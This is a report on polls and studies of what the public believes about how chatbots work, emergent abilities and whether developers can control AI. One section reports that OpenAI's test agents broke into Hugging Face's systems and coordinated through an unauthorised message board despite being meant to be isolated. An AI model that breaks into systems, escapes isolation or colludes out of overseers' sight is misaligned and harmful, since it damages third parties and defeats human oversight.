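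The database picture also has some truth in it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the trained model from the product built around it. The product may search the web or a collection of documents and add what it finds to the model's input, so someone who says a chatbot looks things up may be correctly describing what it did. But the model itself is not a store of answers. Training leaves it with a lossy compression of the training text, and most of what it writes recombines patterns from many sources. Lin grants that models sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially boilerplate and famous texts. Searchlight's option specified an "exact answer", which few replies would fit, but a hurried respondent could have noticed only the part about looking something up.

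Everyday use of AI encourages the same view. YouGov's *AI Usage* poll of 1,082 Americans in April 2026 found that the most common use was looking up the answer to a question, which 60% had done, followed by getting clarification on a complex topic, at 40%.

One might expect people who use chatbots a lot to understand them better. On this question they did not. Mishra reports that 27% of regular users chose next-word guessing and 44% chose the database, almost exactly the figures for everyone. The survey's stated margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample. If the regular users are the 30% or so of respondents who use chatbots at least sometimes, the margin for them is about 6 points, so they could have a small advantage that the survey missed, but hardly a large one. (Frequent users did do better on how AI learns to write, as did college graduates.)

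*PatchLens* (2026), which tests a teaching tool on 61 people without technical training, suggests that users build their picture of a system from its surface behaviour. A fluent, correct reply looks the same whether the program retrieved it or generated it, so a user can read thousands of replies without learning which happened. Direct teaching seems to work better. *PatchLens* cites research by Cho and colleagues in which an interactive explanation of a model's components improved non-experts' understanding of them.

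For the same reason, pollsters should be careful about asking people to rate their own knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, gave Americans a knowledge test and compared their scores with their opinions. Frequent users and people who called themselves advanced or expert tended to hold similar views to low scorers. This fits Searchlight's result, and confidence about AI may come mostly from using it. But the institute has a stake in the subject, so its finding needs independent confirmation.

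### Why "guessing the next word" is not enough

The 28% who chose next-word guessing were right, but this is weak evidence of knowledge, because people clicking at random among four options would choose it 25% of the time. Not everyone was clicking at random, since only 6% chose the human in the background. If random clickers spread evenly over the four options, they made up at most 24% of the sample and added at most 6 points to each answer. That leaves at least about 22% who had some reason for choosing next-word guessing.

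Their reason may not have been an understanding of emergence. A phone keyboard also predicts the next word, and people don't expect it to do arithmetic. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked thousands of Americans for a metaphor for AI, and one described a computer predicting the next word that "has no understanding". That respondent would easily have answered Searchlight's question correctly, but might also have been sure that such a program could never surprise its developers.

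The question does not test whether people understand how learning to predict text can produce other abilities. A model that has to correctly continue "4237 + 5487 =" and countless other sums does better if it can add. If French sentences are followed by their English translations often enough in the training data, it helps to be able to translate. Nobody lists these skills beforehand. A person who knows that chatbots guess words, but not that this can lead to such skills, does not know about emergence even in the broad sense. Understanding the narrower sense also requires a comparison with smaller models, which hardly anyone outside the field could be expected to make.

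Lin makes a similar argument about the slogan that language models are "just" next-word predictors. He accepts that the description is accurate but argues that it doesn't fully describe what a product can do. His example is GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Codex was still predicting the next piece of text, but some of that text was now database queries, and GeneGPT fed the results back to it as further input.

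Lin calls "just autocomplete" a folk theory, an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. Researchers can hold folk theories too, since the term describes the explanation and not the person. He places accounts of language models as "emergent agents" or early minds at the other extreme. He thinks the first kind of theory leads people to underrate what the systems can do, and the second leads them to assume intentions that a good test score does not show. Lin's article bases this argument on other people's studies and does not measure how common either theory is among the public.

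A survey could measure beliefs about emergence more directly by asking whether a model can end up with an ability that its developer neither planned nor knew about, and then asking people to explain their answer. The explanations would matter more than the yes or no, since "yes, because it wants to" and "yes, because nobody can test everything" are very different beliefs.

### Obedient machines and unintended harm

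A University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 came closer to the question of control. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33.3% disagreed, and 25.2% took neither side. Only 7.4% strongly agreed and 7.8% strongly disagreed.

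On another question, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences. Opinion was much firmer here, with 20.1% strongly agreeing and only 2.8% strongly disagreeing. The shares who agreed with each of the two statements add up to 111%, so if the whole sample was asked about both, at least 11% of respondents agreed with both. The true overlap is probably much larger.

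These people are not necessarily contradicting themselves, because a machine that only follows orders can still do a lot of harm if the orders are bad or incomplete. For example, a pupil tells a chatbot to write an essay, the chatbot writes it, and the pupil learns nothing. Job losses would also count as an unintended consequence, and they could come from software that did exactly what its makers planned. The survey did not specify whose intentions it meant.

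The two statements also differed in scope. The one on obedience was about generative AI, such as ChatGPT, while the one on harm was about AI in general, which the survey had described using examples that included self-driving cars and military programmes. A person can consistently think that a chatbot does as it is told and that an automated weapon will go wrong. Since 51.7% expected valuable unintended outcomes, at least 21% must have expected both harmful and valuable ones. Some of these respondents may just have been expressing the sensible general view that new technology has unexpected effects.

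"What humans tell them to do" is ambiguous as well. If it means a programmer's code, the statement is false of language models. If it means a user's request, the statement was roughly true of GPT-3, which only responded to prompts, but it is less true of AI agents, which work out many of their own steps. Neither reading settles what a developer can foresee, because an ability can be emergent even if the model uses it only on request. A specialist who understands emergence well could therefore reasonably agree or disagree with the statement.

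Respondents had also just read the survey's description of AI, which said that it lets machines "learn" and change, and that some of the technologies can therefore work without human supervision. Before the questions on generative AI, they read that it learns patterns from existing data and is "a tool". So the 41.5% is not quite what people would have said without these descriptions. The mention of learning could have lowered the figure and the word "tool" could have raised it, but there is no way to tell without a group that read no description.

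The survey's questions about hallucination, where chatbots make things up, are more revealing. Asked whether AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way, 14.9% of respondents agreed, 48.7% disagreed and 36.4% took neither side. This is about as close as the survey gets to asking whether a system can go wrong when nobody has told it to, and about half of respondents thought it could. Personal experience probably contributes, since 53.3% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Even when an answer is definitive, 74.4% accepted that it might be wrong.

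The public thus seems much more aware that chatbots make mistakes than of why they make them. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database can attribute a false answer to a bad entry, and will expect the developer to find and correct it. They will not see that the same process produces both right and wrong answers, so they may overestimate how easily the developer can fix the error.

Searchlight also asked what hallucination means, and 51% chose the correct answer, while 21% thought the AI was creating images in its mind and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. In the Wisconsin survey, only 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. The samples differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the question format. A list of options lets some people recognise or guess an answer they could not have given on their own, and the same must be true of the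 questions about how chatbots learn and reply.

### What people say without a list of answers

Open questions avoid this problem by letting people answer in their own words. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) groups the replies. About three in ten people named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Smaller shares named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* (8%), images and videos (7%), generative AI or language models (6%), and search engines (3%).

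Popular films therefore seem to matter less than expected, at least as a first association. The 3% for search engines is not evidence against Searchlight's 45% for the database, because Pew asked what AI brings to mind, not how it works. A person who answers "ChatGPT" may think that ChatGPT looks everything up. The same Pew survey found that 48% of adults had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Searchlight's results give little reason to think their understanding has grown as fast.

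Between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, Cheng and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a month on Prolific and asked them for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like", and the researchers told them that accuracy was not the point. After removing 276 replies that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, the researchers had about 11,800 metaphors. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, using software to find clusters and then merging the clusters by hand.

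Tools and brains were the most common metaphors, at 10% each. Search engines made up 9% and libraries 5%, so about 14% of the metaphors were about finding stored information. That is far below the 45% who chose the database in Searchlight's survey. Most of the difference probably comes from asking for a metaphor instead of asking how AI works. Someone who writes "AI is like a friend" is describing what it feels like to use a chatbot, and might still choose the database if asked how it works. School pupils' metaphors have the same limitation. In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, one pupil compared generative AI to a friend because it is always there, which doesn't show how the pupil thinks it produces an answer.

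The less common metaphors are the most interesting on emergence because they allow for abilities that nobody designed. Some people compared AI to a child (4%), an animal (2%) or a growing lifeform such as a plant (2%). One participant wrote that AI absorbs what is around it and eventually does things on its own. Another compared it to teaching a dog tricks by rewarding it, which is a fairly good description of post-training. A third called it a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous. These metaphors also suggest a more realistic idea of developer control than the database metaphor does, because an owner can influence a dog without foreseeing everything it will do. But they also imply that AI has wishes and feelings. The participant who compared AI to a child added that it was proud of its output.

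Over the 16 months, people more often compared AI to a child, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The metaphors became 34% more human-like by the researchers' measure. The study has only 12 monthly readings and ended in August 2024, so it cannot show whether the trend has continued. It also cannot show whether people were learning more about how models work or just using friendlier chatbots.

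### How folk theories form

Interviews and focus groups can show how people form these ideas. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how generative AI chatbots work. Participants had built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from trying chatbots out, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. These theories shaped how they used the chatbots.

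Each of these methods can mislead a sensible person. Someone who takes "machine learning" literally might think a chatbot keeps learning from every conversation. According to Lin, a model's weights do not change during ordinary use, and a product that remembers its users stores notes outside the model. The person is right that the machine learns but wrong about when. This matters for beliefs about control because a program that rewrites itself while millions of people use it would be much harder to restrain than one that stays the same after testing.

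People's reactions to unexpected chatbot output seem to depend on their experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people reacted when a chatbot produced nonsense. Those with a background in computer science or long experience of language models saw it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting autonomously, which unsettled them and left some with a general fear of AI.

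This does not conflict with Searchlight's finding that regular users know no more about how chatbots answer. People may learn from experience that strange replies are common and usually harmless, but not what causes them. The experienced users interpreted the replies better, since a nonsensical reply is not evidence that a chatbot has a will. But "error" would poorly describe PaLM's ability in Bengali, which was a useful skill. Someone who can choose only between "error" and "autonomous act" will misdescribe an emergent ability. The study was about nonsensical replies, so it is unknown whether people would choose the same way if a chatbot showed an unexpected new skill.

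Interviews also show that some people combine different explanations of how AI works, which closed survey questions hide. In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), four interviewees described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data from the internet. Their accounts combined stored knowledge with text generated by predictive algorithms. In Searchlight's survey, they would have had to choose between the database answer and the guessing answer, and either would have misrepresented their view. The same may be true of some of the 45%.

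YouGov tried to combine the depth of an interview with the size of a survey by having an AI interviewer hold 1,184 conversations with members of its American panel in April 2026. The interviewer asked what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies and followed up with no more than 12 questions. One in five raised long-term threats to humanity, a theme that included AI escaping human control, and those who did brought it up nearly six times per conversation on average. A man aged 25 to 34 said that AI should remain a tool so that humans "stay in control of outcomes". He wants humans to have control, but it is unclear whether he thinks developers have it now.

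A woman aged 55 or over said that AI was growing so fast that it would start writing its own code, and was "doing that even now". She may have meant that developers use AI to write software, which is true, or that a chatbot reprograms itself while people are using it, which is not how language models normally work. A follow-up question could have clarified her meaning, but the rest of the published quotation is about who should make decisions about AI.

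### How far these studies reach

YouGov's sample was large, but it was made up of people who had chosen to talk to an AI about AI. YouGov states that they do not represent the country, so its 20% figure applies only to those conversations. The prompt also addressed company leaders, which encourages demands and complaints more than explanations of how the technology works.

With small samples, even random selection would not help much. If four out of ten randomly chosen people describe a chatbot as a data-scraping tool, the share of the population that would do so could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. A dozen interviews would probably miss a belief held by 5% of people. Focus group participants also hear one another's explanations and may adopt them, so agreement among ten people in the same group does not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

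Researchers also can't simply combine the results of these studies. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the plan for a research workshop, points out that methods of studying people's ideas about AI differ in what they assume such an idea is, which makes the results hard to compare. Searchlight treated an idea about AI as a fact that a person either knows or doesn't, Cheng and colleagues as an impression that people express through a comparison, and Li and colleagues as an explanation that people work out as they talk. The same person could tick "database", write "AI is like a child" and then, after ten minutes in a focus group, give a decent account of next-word prediction. It is hard to say which of these ideas she would draw on if a pollster asked whether companies can keep AI under control.

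## Polls on whether AI can be kept under control

In September and October 2026, American pollsters asked whether people worry that AI will act on its own, whether it matters that humans stay in control of it, and whether AI companies do enough to prevent harm. Most respondents expressed concern on each question. But people can want human control or distrust AI companies without doubting that control is possible, so how much the polls show about belief in developer control depends on how each question was worded.

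### AI that acts by itself

A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 US adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September, came closest to asking about loss of control. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others.

Someone can hold the second worry while believing that AI always does what it is told. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write a virus, the chatbot did what the criminal asked and the developer's safeguards failed. The first worry requires a model that does harm nobody asked for. In a 2025 University of Wisconsin-Madison survey, 41.5% said generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. They would presumably rule out such harm, at least from chatbots. Both worries are about restraint, and neither depends on whether the developer foresaw the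 ability.

People can also worry about something they think unlikely. An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about risk instead. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Most adults therefore did not rate every risk as high, and at least 40% must have rated hacking as a high risk but not extinction.

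Even the 73% is hard to interpret, because "AI hacking secure computer systems" could mean an AI agent that breaks in by itself or a thief who uses AI as a tool. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That is a kind of loss of control, but it could happen even if models do exactly what their developers intended.

An older poll came closer to asking about unintended behaviour. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The word "accidentally" excludes deliberate misuse by criminals or hostile governments, but the accident might still be an operator's mistake. And "could" only requires that a catastrophe be possible,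 which is also true of nuclear power and air travel.

Three in four Democrats and Republicans in the AIPI poll also thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Many people would agree that something could eventually happen but would not call it a high risk, so the 33% in October 2026 does not show that Americans have become less worried since the AIPI poll.

### Wanting AI under human control

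The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel between 24 and 28 September. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. Roughly half said the same about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

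The lower figures make the high one more credible. If 80% rated human control as highly important and 50% rated innovation that way, at least 30% rated control as highly important but not innovation, so these respondents were distinguishing between goals. However, the question was about what the government should aim for, not whether anyone has control now, and the phrase "stays under human control" suggests that humans already have it.

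People can want a human in charge even when they don't doubt the machine. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans what they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% chose both. Some may not have believed the premise, and others may have thought that two readers catch more mistakes than one. But many people seem to value human involvement for its own sake, so a widespread wish for control is weak evidence that people think control is failing.

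"Control" can also mean a person's own say over the technology. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives. Someone can want to switch off the AI summaries in a search engine, or to have a say in how their employer screens job applicants with AI, without having any opinion on what developers can foresee or restrain.

Two people the AP interviewed show how easily these meanings mix. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, said there was nothing he could do to control AI, and added, "It's going to evolve." His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, was describing how technologies in general advance when she said that "once you get that ball rolling, it progresses fast on its own". Out of context, her remark sounds like a belief in self-improving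 machines. She also said the speed didn't really bother her.

The public's wish for control also competes with its wish to stay ahead of other countries. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the United States, while 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Yet in the CBS News poll, taken the same week, most people thought the country must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop it altogether. Ipsos made people choose between the two goals, whereas CBS News did not. Many Americans probably want both, but put safety first if they have to choose.

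### Whether companies won't or can't

In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. The phrase "not gone far enough" implies that the companies could do more. A respondent who thinks OpenAI could make its models safe but would rather spend the money on bigger ones will readily say she is worried. Someone who thinks OpenAI is trying its hardest but has no idea how to make them safe will find the question awkward, because she doesn't think the problem is a lack of effort, though she will probably say she is worried too.

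*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a CNN poll of 2,480 adults in May 2026, in which 69% had only a little trust or none at all in AI developers to act in their users' best interests. The question was about developers' intentions rather than their control over AI. Someone could believe that a company fully understands its models and still distrust it for using that understanding to keep people hooked.

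In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had little or no confidence, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. A company can be irresponsible by cutting corners or by building something it does not understand. Most people probably take the question to be about conduct, but some of the 59% must doubt that companies understand what they are building.

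The polling company Verasight asked about motives more bluntly in June 2026. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of 1,690 adults said that the regulations AI companies propose for their own industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while only 9% said they are designed mainly to protect the public. People who distrust the companies' motives are not necessarily pessimistic about the technology, and they may still think the companies are competent.

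Answers about confidence also depend on who is in office. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Guskin and Schreier suggest that this may be because a Democrat was president in 2024 and a Republican is president now.

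The same thing may be happening to trust in companies. 65% of Democrats now lack confidence in them, compared with 53% of Republicans, whereas two years ago there was no meaningful difference. Both groups are judging the same models, so if their answers depended mainly on whether they thought anyone could control the technology, supporters of one party would have little reason to become more confident in regulation while supporters of the other became less confident.

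Referring to a disagreement over a particular model, Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. The government got 30% and the developer, Anthropic, got 14%. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Judging whether a model is safe requires foreseeing what it will do, so the question is partly about foresight, though a respondent could also distrust Anthropic's honesty about its own product. When pollsters explicitly let people say they don't know enough to answer a technical question about AI, more than half may do so, and polls without that option count many of them as optimists or pessimists.

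None of these questions measures whether people think developers understand their models or can predict what the next one will do. A pollster could measure this by splitting the usual question into two parts. The first part would ask whether a company that put safety before profit and spent whatever it took could reliably foresee what its models would be able to do, and whether it could reliably stop them from doing harm. The second would ask whether real companies will make that effort. People who answer yes to the first part and no to the second doubt companies' willingness, while those who answer no to the first doubt their ability and would not be reassured by a change of management or motive. Both parts would need a "don't know" option.

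### Britain, Russia and elsewhere

British evidence is more positive, though it is about chatbots rather than control. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found 77% enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% worried about their potential risks, so at least 47% were both. Polls that make people choose between excitement and concern miss this group unless they include a separate option for it.

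The sample probably makes Britain look keener on AI than it is. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an opt-in platform, and matched their sample to the country on age, gender and region. But 59% of their respondents had a university degree, and 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. An earlier British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 63% of respondents called language models beneficial and 47% were concerned about them.

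Enock and Margetts also asked whether people trust chatbots to give accurate information about health, elections, legal matters, climate change and public services. Between 63% and 70% did at least somewhat, depending on the topic. This is compatible with American polls that find little trust in AI companies, since someone can believe ChatGPT's account of a tenancy law and still think OpenAI would sell her data.

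The most direct question about loss of control comes from a Russian poll. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the science magazine Naked Science and the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% called them rather justified, 31% thought them exaggerated, and 10% could not say. The article rounds the combined 59% up to "over 60%". Its headline, that most Russians called the threat real, slightly overstates the result, since a fear can be justified even if the event is unlikely.

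The wording is better than in most of the American polls because it offers both sides and does not mention companies, so dislike of Silicon Valley is less likely to affect the result. It still leaves open why control might fail, which could be because developers misjudge a model, a government builds a weapon recklessly, or everyone comes to depend on the machines.

In Russia, 68% of people over 60 thought the fears justified, but 49% of those under 30 did. In the United States, younger people are more pessimistic than older people on several questions. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, and the AP-NORC poll found more concern about the speed of development among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. The countries may really differ, but the polls also asked different questions. Young Americans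 may have been thinking of entry-level jobs when asked about AI's effect on society, while the Russian question left jobs out.

Confidence in governments differs even more between countries. Axios cites a 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG in which 86% of people in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI. The figures for the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom were between 45% and 49%. Researchers in Beijing understood the technology no better than those in London, so these answers mostly measure trust in the state. Some Chinese respondents may also have hesitated to criticise their government.

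### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the public got a real example of AI agents doing something their developer had not intended. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. In August, an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

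OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, so it was looking for the ability they used in the break-in. The break-in was mainly a failure of restraint, made worse because OpenAI took a week to discover it. People could still stop the agents, so it was not a complete loss of control. Nor was it an example of emergence in the narrow sense, although the way the agents organised themselves seems to have surprised their developer.

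Did it change what people think? The Reuters/Ipsos poll found 39% saying that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question first appeared in March. To check whether two polls really differ, a statistician calculates a margin for the change between them:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. If the August poll also had 1,277 respondents, the margin is about 3.8 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 6.8, so the difference between 36% and 39% is not statistically significant. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time.

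Opinion may still have changed, because polls of this size would detect a real 3-point rise in the share only about one time in three. Each poll would need about 2,000 people for a 3-point gap to be statistically significant. In practice it would need more, because pollsters weight some answers more heavily than others, which makes the results less precise.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 Americans in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, well within the 4.8-point margin of error for that change after allowing for weighting. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, far outside that margin. Public opinion on AI can therefore change enough within months for a poll of this size to detect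 it.

A more basic problem with using the Reuters/Ipsos figures to judge the effect of the break-in is that both polls came after it. The August figure could already reflect any shock from July. By 20 September people had also heard other alarming news. An Anthropic researcher had publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of those polled had been following reports that big AI developers wanted the industry to slow down. Even a clear rise between August and September could therefore not be attributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

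Polls on how fast AI is advancing allow a comparison of opinion before and after July, though different pollsters conducted them. The earliest figures below are from 2023 (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*), and the February 2026 figures are from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
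|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The share saying "too fast" was almost the same before and after the break-in. But Pew counted people who were not sure, and the AP-NORC figures can include very few of them. Among those who gave an opinion, "too fast" fell from 75% in the Pew poll to 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The break-in seems unlikely to have made anyone more relaxed, and the fall probably comes from unsure people choosing "about right" when they had to pick an answer. Small differences in a question affect the results a good deal. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May, and the results for each party on a similar question about three weeks later suggest a total in the mid-60s.

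The "negative impact" question shows the same effect on a larger scale. Only 50% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample took a side, with 39% answering negative and 11% positive. The rest were not sure or did not answer. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, nearly everyone took a side, and 57% called AI bad for society. That is 18 points above September's 39%, six times the change from August to September, so most of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked the question.

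In AIPI's 2023 poll, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good and 13% that it would be bad. These results do not show that support fell, because AIPI polled voters while Ipsos polled all adults, and about a third of the Ipsos sample took neither side. They also give no sign of the surge in support one might have expected after three years of much more powerful models and a break-in by AI agents. AIPI had already found that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

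Pew has the best long-running series, having asked nearly the same question since 2021. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, during ChatGPT's first months. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, even as AI continued to progress. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, it was 52% (Pew Research Center (2026)).

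Some other measures have changed. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. The 2026 survey came soon after the break-in, but the break-in may not explain the rise, because the surveys were nearly two years apart and job losses and data centres could also have angered people. An annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup found that attitudes to AI became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

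To test properly whether the break-in changed opinion, pollsters would need to ask the same people the same question before and after it. The Annenberg survey is well suited to this. Its second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and 1,241 of its respondents had also taken part in the first. Following individuals reduced the margin of error on a change in expected impact from 4.8 points to 3.7. In a third round, researchers could question the same people again and also ask whether they had heard of Hugging Face.

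## Where the public and AI specialists answer the same questions

Polls show that many people worry about AI and distrust the companies that build it, but they don't show whether those people are mistaken. One way to check is to ask the same questions of people who research or build AI for a living. If the answers differ, the specialists may know something the public doesn't, but they may also have different interests or values, or be guessing too.

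### Less impressed and more worried

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared the answers of 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry with those of 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange website. Most respondents lived in Europe, and about 30% of the public group worked in technology, though not in AI. Because respondents chose to take part, the difference between the groups is more informative than either group's own figures, but it is still only a rough estimate.

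Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was most favourable to AI. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's test statistics, gives the chance that a randomly chosen practitioner gave a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of the public, with ties counted as half. 50% would mean no difference.

| Question | Practitioners' average | Public's average | Chance that the practitioner's answer is higher |
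|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI be creative? | 2.53 | 1.50 | 73% |
| How is AI affecting society now? | 2.54 | 1.60 | 71% |
| How will it affect society in the long term? | 2.57 | 1.77 | 66% |
| Can AI generate art? | 2.49 | 1.61 | 66% |
| Can AI think and be conscious? | 2.22 | 1.44 | 65% |
| Will AI ever need protections like human rights? | 2.29 | 1.75 | 62% |

The practitioners were less negative than the public but not enthusiastic, since all their averages are below the midpoint of 3. Among practitioners, 46% called AI's present impact negative, compared with 83% of the public group. For the long-term impact, it was 51% of practitioners and 77% of the public group.

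A larger Pew survey from 2024 found a similar gap but more optimism in both groups. According to Loakman and Lin, 56% of the American AI experts in Pew's sample and 17% of the public expected a favourable long-term impact, compared with 33% and 10% in their own survey. Specialists were more positive than the public in both surveys, but 56% and 33% are too far apart for either to be taken as the view of specialists in general.

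The question about creativity is the closest to one about emergence, because someone who thinks AI can't produce anything new will probably not expect it to develop skills its makers didn't foresee. In the public group, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. But "creative" has no agreed meaning. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may call any new combination of words creative, while other people may expect an intention behind it. Two people could therefore agree about what a model did and still give opposite answers. The survey had no question about whether developers can foresee or restrain what their models do.

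The more worried group rated AI's mental powers lower. One would expect the opposite if films about conscious machines were behind the public's worry. Respondents most often mentioned harm to the reliability of information, and a chatbot can fill the internet with false articles without being conscious or creative.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. Both groups were asked about rules for AI systems that can perceive and feel, so their answers may not apply to AI in general.

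Among the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. However, 78% of researchers and 70% of the public rejected the claim that governments should never regulate them. In addition, 68% of researchers and 85% of the public wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now, although the statement did not specify the risks. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about how soon and how strictly to act. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of researchers.

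### Who forecasts progress better?

Forecasts are a fairer test of foresight than opinions because they eventually turn out right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions but need not know much about AI. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

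One question used the time horizon, a measure of how difficult a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success.

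A horizon of three hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can mark, whereas most office work depends on colleagues and on knowing what happened last week. A three-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can do 80% of whatever a professional does in three hours.

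| Median forecast, or share of respondents | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
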